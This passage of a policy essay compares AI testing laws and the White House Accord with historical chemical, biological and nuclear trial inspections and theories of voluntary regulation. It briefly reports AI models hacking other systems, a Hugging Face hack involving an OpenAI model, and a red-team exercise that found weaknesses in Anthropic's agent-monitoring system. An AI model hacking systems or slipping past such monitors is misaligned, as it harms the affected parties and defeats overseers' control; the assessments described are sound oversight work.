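Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their use of "third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Its main addition is a duty to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (both clauses quoted in Charnock and colleagues). The audits start in 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls SB 315 the first state law to require them.

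The Illinois audit checks whether a company has done what the law requires, rather than testing what its models can do. A company with a dangerous model could therefore pass if it had published a framework and followed it. But the audit makes the promises in a framework more reliable. If a company writes that a government institute will test each major model before release, an auditor can check whether this happened, which nobody outside Google could do for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies may respond by promising less.

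The yearly schedule is also too slow for testing. Developers now release models every few months, and both the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes took place within a single month. An annual audit can find a pattern of skipped tests but would usually come too late to affect a particular launch.

### The White House Accord

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new promises when they signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises its four points: the companies will adopt controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, submit to independent assessment, and have an independent board committee review their progress. The government announced no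 means of enforcing these commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

The accord initially had no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and at the start of December it agreed deadlines with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

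The auditors will therefore start work a month before there are any standards for them to check. Stan adds that they have no deadline for finishing. The companies hire the auditors, and the reported terms give the US institute no role in choosing them or reading their conclusions. Microsoft, which signed an access agreement with the institute in May, isn't among the six.

Trump doubted that outsiders could do much, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." But the Commerce Department had already tested frontier models for two years, and independent researchers had recently gone further than the institutes. Charnock and colleagues describe two "embedded assessments", in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to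 attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

The second assessment was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. After these two trials, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host more such assessments.

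Charnock and colleagues want these audits to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a way to take the most serious unresolved problems to the government. If the companies gave the accord's auditors those terms, the auditors would learn more than officials could under any law except the EU's. The published deadlines don't require the companies to do this. The companies could also meet them with an audit based on a few interviews and a folder of policies.

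The table compares the four laws and the accord.

| Law or agreement | Can a public body test the model? | Outside check on the company | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on either of two grounds; testing before release is legally uncertain | Outside evaluators for those who sign the Code, with two exceptions | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | None required, but companies must disclose the role of any evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
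| New York RAISE Act | No | None required | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yearly audit of compliance | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | An auditor whom the company hires | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; not enforceable |

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would compel testing more clearly than any other bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers of the largest models from releasing them unless they took part, with fines starting at $1 million a day. The bill is closer to a compulsory version of the 2024 memoranda than anything that has passed in Europe or the states, although it would give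 the work to a department with nuclear weapons laboratories instead of the US institute.

The Center for American Progress names two newer proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to set rules for frontier models. Soares describes a kill-switch proposal that would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that posed severe risks. That would be valuable in an emergency like the Hugging Face hack, but it wouldn't give officials the access they would need to judge when to stop a model. The House bill that would establish the US institute in law could make its testers' position more secure, but it wouldn't require any company to give them access.

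None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive", Duball reports. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

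### How much the laws took from the institutes

The European rule on logging is the best candidate for a rule borrowed from voluntary testing, though no link is documented. It matches the companies' promise to keep no logs of the UK institute's tests. The Commission may have known of that promise, because TIME reported it a year and a half before the Commission adopted its regulation. But the regulation's introductory paragraphs base its access rules on the AI Act and don't mention either institute. Any careful tester would also want to hide its questions from the company, so the Commission could have arrived at the rule independently.

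The Commission has at least one regular channel for learning from the institutes. Christoph describes an international network, with the EU, the United States and Britain among its members, that is developing shared approaches to evaluation. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Neither fact shows that a particular British or American test has entered European practice, and there is no documented transfer of institute staff to the AI Office. The clearest evidence will come when the office chooses the tests for its first evaluation.

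The main duty in the American states is easier to trace, and it came from the companies' own practice rather than from the institutes. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting wasn't consistent enough. The law made publishing them compulsory. Illinois then used California's wording for its clause on third parties, and New York amended its law to resemble California's. There is no documented borrowing from the institutes' test methods, staff or contract terms in any of the three laws, or in the published commitments of the White House Accord.

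This pattern makes sense given what legislators could see. Frameworks were public, and the Seoul commitments had described what they should contain. The 2024 access agreements were confidential, so drafters in California or Illinois had no terms to copy. Confidentiality helped the institutes get access to models, but it also kept legislators from learning which terms had worked.

The implementing regulation also makes it harder to reuse the institutes' experience in Europe. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable guard against bias, but most people with recent experience of testing frontier models got it under agreements with the companies, and Christoph warns that qualified independent evaluators are already scarce. Such contracts don't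 automatically exclude anyone, so the Commission could still appoint experienced testers if it were willing to defend its choice when the company objected.

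## Trial inspections before the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties

Arms control negotiators in the late 1980s had far more evidence to draw on than the legislators who wrote the first AI laws. Governments practised inspections at their own chemical plants and sent the results to diplomats in Geneva, who were still writing the treaty that would make such inspections compulsory. That treaty took effect, but a similar effort on biological weapons collapsed in 2001. Nuclear inspectors ran a smaller set of trials, which led to new legal powers for them within a few years.

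### Practice inspections at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. It is hard to police because ordinary factories can make poison gas. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. Inspectors therefore needed to enter private companies' plants, and the companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

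From 1984 the negotiators worked on a shared draft, the "rolling text". The Netherlands and Australia ran early trials, and in February 1988 the Soviet Union proposed larger ones. According to Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), the negotiators wrote common guidelines that year, and 18 countries had submitted results by the end of 1989, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, Japan and Brazil. The chairman of the talks on the trials summarized the findings in a 12-page UN report, *National trial inspections* (1989). *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a study for the US arms control agency, reports more than 40 trials at civilian and military sites by mid-1991.

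Most of the early trials took place at plants that made or used Schedule 2 chemicals, the draft's middle category of risk. Inspectors ran into problems the drafters had not solved. In plants that used the same equipment for several products, it was unclear which part of the site counted as the "facility". The draft also relied on a written agreement with each plant about what inspectors could see, and the model agreements didn't suit these plants. It was also unclear how far inspectors could rely on a company's production records, which might reduce the need to take chemical samples.

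West Germany tested a shorter type of inspection in June 1989. Under its proposal, inspectors would choose plants at random, arrive at short notice and analyse samples on site with portable instruments. They would look only for listed chemicals that the plant had failed to declare. West Germany reported that a few hours were enough for such an inspection.

Britain concentrated its trial inspections on military sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office specialist, later listed the lessons, which appear in Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). He concluded that hosts could allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. When they didn't know an answer, they did better to find it than to guess. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspect that someone was leading them.

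In September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed a memorandum of understanding agreeing to visit each other's sites. Over about a year, Soviet delegations visited seven American sites, including a DuPont plant in New Jersey and an Akzo plant in West Virginia. Unlike the AI companies' 2024 memoranda, this one was public, and Bernauer printed it in full in a 1990 United Nations report.

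The national trials were less demanding than real inspections would be. Ross and colleagues point out that only citizens of the host country took part, so nobody needed an interpreter and no inspector came from a rival power. Later exercises used teams of about ten people, although a real inspection of a large site could need many more. The tests of AI models have been more realistic in that the testers came from outside the company.

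### How companies kept their secrets

A visiting chemist could learn a great deal from a plant's pipework, production plans or customer list. In 1989 France proposed a separate annex to the chemical weapons treaty on confidential information, and the negotiators began drafting one. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes four proposed levels of secrecy: information the inspectorate could publish, information it could share with member governments, information reserved for its own staff, and the most sensitive material, which could not leave the plant. Inspectorate employees would sign secrecy agreements that remained in force after they left the inspectorate.

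During a visit, the hosts could use "managed access", which let them cover equipment or keep inspectors out of part of a room as long as they found another way to show that nothing illegal was there. Britain had tried a version in which inspectors saw only a random selection of places. After four trials at military facilities, it concluded that inspectors could do their job even where the armed forces stored nuclear weapons.

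However, the draft exempted the new organisation from liability if its staff leaked a secret. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that American companies might want their own government to compensate them for such losses, which it would have to agree to do voluntarily.

Greco also warned against too much secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had faced few serious allegations of leaks. By 1991 its critics worried more that it told the public too little for anyone to judge how well inspections worked.

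### What reached the final treaty

The table shows the treaty's rules for routine inspections, as the Office of Technology Assessment describes them. The rules are lighter for less dangerous chemicals.

| Chemicals at the plant | Notice | Maximum length | Written agreement with the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest ingredients | 24 hours | Set in the agreement | Required |
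| Schedule 2: other potential agents and key ingredients | 48 hours | 96 hours | Required unless the government and the inspectorate waive it |
| Schedule 3: older agents and ingredients with wide commercial uses | 120 hours | 24 hours | Optional |
| Other organic chemicals in large quantities | 120 hours | 24 hours | Optional |

The evidence that the trials informed these rules is stronger than the evidence that they caused any one of them. For example, the trials had exposed faults in the written agreements, and Sweden wanted to drop them because they cost too much, but the treaty kept them where the risk was highest. The short inspections in the last two rows resemble West Germany's experiment, but by then the chemical industry was also pressing for wider and lighter coverage.

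Managed access has the clearest connection to the trials. Britain had proposed alternatives to full access before 1988, so the idea didn't come from a trial, but British military exercises gave other governments evidence that it worked. The treaty allows managed access both at Schedule 3 plants and in "challenge inspections", in which one government asks inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another country. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, recalled that negotiators first saw challenge inspections as a dramatic last resort and found it hard to agree how far they should reach.

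Governments practised challenge inspections, but no country requested one in the treaty's first five years, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Tucker suggests several possible reasons, including the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request. Trials that teach inspectors how to search a building can't make a government willing to request an inspection of another country.

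### Why American chemical companies supported inspection

American chemical companies once lobbied against limits on gas warfare. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, their attitude changed after public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam. Their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, represented more than 90% of national production capacity and began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made such weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales, and opposing one would look terrible. They also thought a treaty might come anyway and wanted to help write it.

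In 1987 the association formally committed itself to the treaty, and senior executives met regularly with American officials. Two years later, companies with about 95% of the world's production capacity sent representatives to a conference in Canberra to meet the negotiators. At Senate hearings on ratification, the association's president, Fred Webber, said the industry had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

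The industry also asked for more inspections than governments wanted. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections at any plant able to make warfare agents or their ingredients. Most plants that made the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so a narrow treaty would have put most of the burden on Western companies. Broader coverage would include their foreign competitors and leave each plant with a small chance of being inspected. The US government initially liked the proposal, then worried about exposing sensitive military sites and helped to narrow it.

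Companies also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. Webber warned that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the Senate didn't approve the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it took effect. Congress still had to pass a law binding American companies, which it did in 1998. Years of practice had made that law easier to accept, but inspectors could not have relied on companies' goodwill without it.

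### The failure of the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add a way to check compliance. They too had trials to draw on. Canada and the Netherlands had inspected a large vaccine plant together in 1993, and Britain and Brazil practised a joint visit in 1996.

American companies were much more hostile to this protocol than chemical firms had been to theirs. In the late 1990s, negotiators discussed "clarification visits" to facilities. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the heads of three associations, representing drug makers, biotechnology firms and makers of animal medicines, wrote to the national security adviser to oppose the visits. A drug company had more to lose from a single sample than a bulk chemical maker did. Woollett, who worked for the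 drug makers' association, cites a 1999 American law recognising that one strain of bacteria can represent a large share of a company's investment.

The same law proposed a series of trial visits to American industry. But the negotiations were already in their fifth year and had less than two years left, so the trials would have come too late to shape most of the text. Companies had also not committed themselves to the protocol in the way the chemical industry had committed itself to its treaty by 1987.

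Biological weapons were also technically harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent normally takes tonnes of ingredients, whereas someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines, and then sterilise the tanks before an inspector arrives. Dangerous organisms also occur in nature and in legitimate laboratories, so finding one proves little. The American negotiator Donald Mahley called the difficulty of designing a mechanism suited to biology "inherent", in a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025).

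Supporters of the protocol thought this was the wrong standard. In their view, visits didn't have to catch every violation if they made a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme. That is reasonable, but a protocol of this kind would have given much weaker assurance than chemical inspections do, while creating a risk that companies took seriously.

In February 2001, negotiators made progress on "transparency visits", according to the Arms Control Association. That month the new Bush administration began a review of American policy, and on 25 July Mahley announced that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. USINFO (2001), a US government news service, also reported that he denied lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. The denial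 is plausible, since the government had its own defence research to protect, but the risk to business secrets was both the companies' main worry and one of his stated reasons.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The talks might have failed anyway, because other governments were withholding agreement until the negotiators met their demands. Years later, CSIS, a Washington think tank, was still asking industry scientists to plan trial inspections, with the chemical industry as their model. In October 2025 the BWC Working Group was still considering what measures to adopt and whether any should be legally binding, according to its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

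### Nuclear field trials and the Additional Protocol

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite having a full inspection agreement, and a dispute with North Korea soon exposed similar weaknesses. In response, the agency started Programme 93+2 in 1993, so called because it was meant to produce reform proposals within two years.

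One promising method was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the microscopic particles the cloth picks up. The mix of uranium isotopes can reveal whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if they have cleaned the room. Inspectors and national laboratories tried this and other methods in 11 countries, mostly near nuclear facilities, collecting water, sediment, plants and soil as well as swipe samples. *Environmental monitoring safeguards applications* describes swipes combined with particle analysis as particularly powerful.

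The agency then divided its proposals by the legal authority they needed. Inspectors could already take swipe samples at places they were entitled to visit, so the agency's board approved this without a new treaty. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* describes how collection began in 1996, initially at enrichment plants and at sites with shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Other measures, including access to more places and more information, required governments to accept new duties.

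For those, the IAEA presented a draft protocol to its board in December 1995. A special committee approved a revised text on 4 April 1997, according to *Strengthened IAEA Safeguards System Approved* (Peterson, 1997), and the board adopted the Model Additional Protocol that May. The text follows the evidence from the trials fairly closely. The trials had concentrated on short distances, and the protocol lets inspectors take samples at particular locations but not across wide areas until the board approves the method.

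Iraq prompted the board to act, and the field trials gave it confidence in the method. Unlike the biological negotiators, the agency already employed inspectors and had binding agreements to build on. But the Additional Protocol binds only governments that accept it, and North Korea, whose conduct had helped prompt the reform, never did.

### Conditions for turning practice into law

All three efforts included trials, so the trials alone can't explain why the biological one failed. Its negotiators also had a draft text, so that wasn't enough either. The chemical and nuclear trials showed that inspectors could answer a useful question, such as whether a plant was making an undeclared chemical, without too great a burden, but biological inspectors could rarely expect such a clear answer.

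Companies' incentives also differed. Chemical firms expected a treaty and stood to lose trade if their country did not join, so the industry used its expertise to fix the draft. Drug companies could keep their existing business if the protocol failed, so their associations used their expertise to resist visits.

American support may have mattered most. The United States proposed a draft chemical treaty in 1984, and the Soviet Union's later acceptance of intrusive inspections removed the main obstacle. In 2001 the United States rejected the biological text outright. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, and they overlap, since an American government is more likely to back inspections that its industry supports and its experts think will work. The trials seem to have done more to improve rules that governments already wanted than to persuade reluctant governments.

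### How AI testing differs

AI changes much faster than the technologies in these treaties. Nine years passed between the Soviet proposal for chemical trials and the treaty's entry into force, and a method of detecting nerve agent that was useful at the start was still useful at the end. An AI test can become too easy for new models within months. The chemical negotiators faced a slower version of this problem, because companies kept inventing new substances. They planned a way to revise the lists of chemicals without formally amending the treaty, and an AI law could do the same for its tests and thresholds.

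AI oversight also involves far fewer companies. The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, and about 140 companies were likely to face routine inspections and the more detailed reporting, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. Random visits made sense with that many sites. A government can test every major model from a handful of AI developers, but each developer has far more bargaining power than a single chemical firm did, and one refusal could leave a large share of the most advanced models untested.

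Chemical inspectors also had a defined ban to enforce, so they could look for particular substances and compare what they found with a company's declaration. AI testers often try to discover what a model can do, and governments haven't agreed which abilities should prevent its release. A developer can't show that a model has no undiscovered dangerous abilities in the way a chemical plant's managers could show that a tank held only solvent.

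The greatest weakness in the comparison is that AI testing has no negotiated text. When chemical inspectors found that a model agreement didn't suit a certain kind of plant, the negotiators could rewrite it. The American and British institutes had no draft law to try out when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, so the tests could reveal faults in an AI model or a method but not in a proposed legal duty. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could publish a draft duty with deadlines, secrecy rules and a right of appeal, and ask a willing company to go through its next test as though the duty were already law.

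## Arguments that voluntary testing prepares for law or forestalls it

AI testers have no draft law to try out, so they can prepare for one only indirectly. Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it helps legislators learn what to require, develops staff and tools, makes compliance cheaper, and gives participating companies a reason to want their rivals bound by the same rules. Critics reply that it removes the pressure for a law and lets companies set the terms. Much of the evidence comes from environmental regulation, where researchers have years of pollution data.

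### How a soft rule hardens

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) why governments often begin with weak commitments. They rate an agreement on obligation (how far it legally binds the parties), precision (how exactly it defines their duties) and delegation (how much power it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it). Hard law scores high on all three, and soft law falls short on at least one. They see soft law as useful in its own right rather than as failed hard law, because it is quicker to negotiate, restricts each party's freedom less, and lets everyone learn how a rule works before committing to it.

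Abbott and Snidal wrote about agreements between countries, but their scales also fit AI testing. The 2024 memoranda seem to score low on all three, while the EU's AI Act scores high. A legislature could also harden the rules one part at a time. It could make access compulsory and define when access begins, but leave the release decision with the company. That would raise obligation and precision without giving officials power over release, which companies have most reason to fear.

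The weak point in the argument about learning is that people can learn from soft law only if they can see it, and the drafters of the American state laws couldn't read the access agreements.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out stages by which voluntary testing could harden into mandatory oversight. Companies would start by sharing the results of their own safety tests. Government institutes would then run tests themselves, perhaps with access to the model weights. Eventually a regulator would decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models, and could demand more tests or stronger safeguards first. Similarly, companies would at first only notify the government of large training runs, but would later need its approval. If a company refused to take part, governments could deny it the large stocks of advanced chips it needs.

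Belfield expected the early steps to create pressure for "closing loopholes, harmonising standards and preventing free-riding". But four months after he wrote, President Trump rescinded the American reporting duty that those steps built on. In June 2026 the government went almost straight to controlling releases, by letter, skipping the independent tests and published standards that Belfield had placed in between.

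A newer version of the argument concerns Trump's June 2026 order. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order disclaims licensing but builds "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need" in the form of a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. Opponents of regulation expected much the same but did not want it. According to Lawfare, David Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a "voluntary" review could become de facto licensing. The benchmark would save a future Congress some work, though its secrecy would make it a poor basis for a law that companies could challenge in court.

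### Staff, tools and cheaper compliance

Germany already had a binding law, the EU's AI Act, when it decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, explains that national security remains the responsibility of each EU country, and that without its own testers Germany would depend on what foreign institutes chose to share. By early August, a small core of the German institute was operating inside two existing federal agencies.

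Recruitment will take longer. LawAI cites a survey that found pay for AI safety specialists had risen 45% since 2023, and German public-sector pay is far below what companies offer. LawAI suggests making the institute a state-owned company so that it could pay more. A government that passed a testing law before solving these problems would have to solve them in a hurry while companies waited for their test results. This is the best-supported argument that voluntary testing prepares for law.

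But the German plans also show why a good voluntary institute may be hard to turn into part of a compulsory regime. One of the two host agencies helps enforce the AI Act, so a developer might fear that the agency would use what the developer told the testers to request a European Commission investigation. LawAI therefore suggests that the institute give regulators only general findings, with nothing confidential about a particular developer. That would protect the institute's access, but it would also keep its most useful evidence from the people who enforce the law.

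Voluntary testing can also make a later legal requirement cheaper for companies to meet. Charnock and colleagues recommend using contract templates instead of drafting each agreement from scratch, and naming a person at each company to coordinate the testers' visits. A company that has already paid for these arrangements, and for secure ways to share an unreleased model, would have few new expenses if the law required them.

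### Companies that want their rivals bound

A company that already bears a cost has a reason to want its competitors to bear it too. The economist Thomas Lyon describes a successful case in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). DuPont was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its profit margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by 1999. After new scientific evidence appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999, and in June 1990 governments amended the protocol to end all production by 2000. DuPont gained the most because it had a substantial lead in substitutes.

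Lyon argues that DuPont's promise was more persuasive than lobbying because it was evidence about the cost of giving up CFCs. If one company could do so voluntarily, governments could ask the others to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have given legislators similar evidence, because they have spent two years submitting unreleased models for testing while remaining among the leading developers. Both companies now favour some form of compulsory testing.

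The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because DuPont could sell its substitutes to customers who had to give up CFCs, whereas an AI developer has nothing to sell to a rival that must submit to testing. The developer gains only if testing costs or delays the rival more. Lyon also warns that a rule of this kind can hurt competition and do little else if officials care mainly about favoured companies. In AI, that could mean tests that large developers can easily afford but small ones can't.

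Governments can give companies a more direct stake in a future law. The George W. Bush administration promised that companies cutting greenhouse gases early would receive credit if cuts ever became mandatory. The credits would have value only if a law passed, so they gave companies a reason to support one. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had cut its emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level, decided to testify in favour of climate legislation and wanted those cuts to count. An AI law could similarly count tests completed under an access agreement towards a company's first legal duties. However, Congress never passed the national cap that would have given the climate credits their value.

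### Self-regulation that heads off a law

The same kind of voluntary effort can make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a contest between companies and the public. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. It will do so only if

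benefit under the law − benefit from voluntary restraint > cost of the campaign.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If companies volunteer measures worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign and still ends up with 70. The companies avoid the additional restrictions that would have provided the other 30, as well as the expense of a political fight.

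Forestalling a law therefore needn't harm the public. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which some people gain and nobody loses, once the cost of influencing policy is included. But the public has to know what the voluntary measures are worth. If people believe the measures are worth 70 when they are really worth 30, they will give up a campaign that would have left them 40 better off. People can easily make that mistake when agreements and test results are unpublished.

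Maxwell and his co-authors tested the theory on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases as the threat grew. If AI companies had accepted testing only to avoid a law, they should have lost interest in 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned the American reporting duty and Britain put off its bill. Instead, their cooperation deepened. They still faced European duties and state bills, and they were getting expert security testing, so avoiding a law may still have been a motive, but it is unlikely to have been the only one.

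Voluntary testing could weaken demand for a law even if nobody intended it to. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. By May 2026 the US institute had agreements with five leading American developers, which is close to that level of participation. If the result holds for AI, recruiting the last few companies would improve the testing but also reduce demand for a law.

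*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, by contrast, reports two studies in which announcements of changed corporate practices could increase public support for legislation, depending on people's politics. People can take a company's action as a sign that a problem is serious, as well as a sign that someone is handling it. In Britain, ministers cited the institute's access as a reason to wait before legislating, while Liam Byrne's committee took it as a foundation for a law.

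Delay also does more harm in AI than in most industries. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. When developers release new models every few months, several generations come out during a two-year delay.

Lyon argues that industries tend to regulate themselves when a law seems likely, but that the American government tends to set up voluntary programmes when a law has become politically impossible. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed taxing energy. It gave up by June after industry resisted, and its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. If companies expect help and good publicity after defeating a bill, they have more reason to fight it. The AI institutes offer companies free expertise and a good reputation,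 which could create the same incentive, although nobody has shown that it changed any company's lobbying.

### Promises without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which helped shape the chemical weapons treaty, also created one of the best-known voluntary safety programmes. It launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association expelled none for falling short.

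King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and sector.

Members were initially dirtier than non-members. They also improved more slowly in the simpler models, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The cautious conclusion is that joining had no measurable benefit. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an observer could have credited the programme with progress that was happening anyway. Members may have looked worse because they reported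 their pollution more carefully than non-members. The models also explained little of the variation between companies.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. It had twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". The AI institutes are informed outsiders, which makes their work more credible than the chemical companies' self-assessments, but they have no sanctions and no regulator to which they can refer a company.

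Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. An earlier paper by the same researchers, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), looked at facilities that promised the Environmental Protection Agency they would police themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution and regulators inspected them less, but the evidence for both effects was strong only at facilities with clean records.

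Maxwell and his co-authors found that companies polluted less when their industry faced a general political threat of regulation. This seems to conflict with the findings of Short and Toffel, who instead measured the effect of explicit threats of sanctions. The distinction matters for the promises Anthropic made to get Fable back in June 2026, because the Commerce Department attached a threat to them. If AI companies behave like factories, such a threat is a bad way to get a promise kept, and the best conditions would be steady inspection of every developer and commitments made before anyone was in trouble.

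### Who sets the terms

Voluntary programmes work best on the companies that need them least. Lyon recounts how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37% and save $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to try similar projects, and none accepted. The Next Web makes the same point about Trump's June 2026 order, which lets a developer racing to release a product decline to take part.

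Companies that are willing to be tested can still limit the scheme to what suits them. LawAI reports that German industry associations want the new institute to have a narrow research role, clearly separate from the regulators. If an institute accepts a narrow role in exchange for access, the companies it tests have helped to define that role.

The more serious fear is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. Just Security sees something like it in the June order, which it says relies on alliances with "self-interested private sector elites". The evidence on the testers is mixed. The US institute's mission now includes protecting American developers, but the British institute has found weaknesses in every system it tested and published an account of its own accident. Dependence on the companies seems to affect what testers can ask for more than what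 they find.

A statute wouldn't cure capture, because agencies with strong legal powers also grow close to the industries they oversee, but it could at least set terms that a company can't bargain away. Charnock and colleagues suggest terms for outside evaluators who work inside a company. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing to share information, and it could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings. The evaluators would tell readers whether the missing material affected their conclusions.

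Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, said after the summer's accidents with AI agents that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and the power to investigate serious cases. Investigations are a good first thing to make mandatory, because the company with the most to explain after an accident has the least reason to volunteer information.

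### The case for keeping testing voluntary
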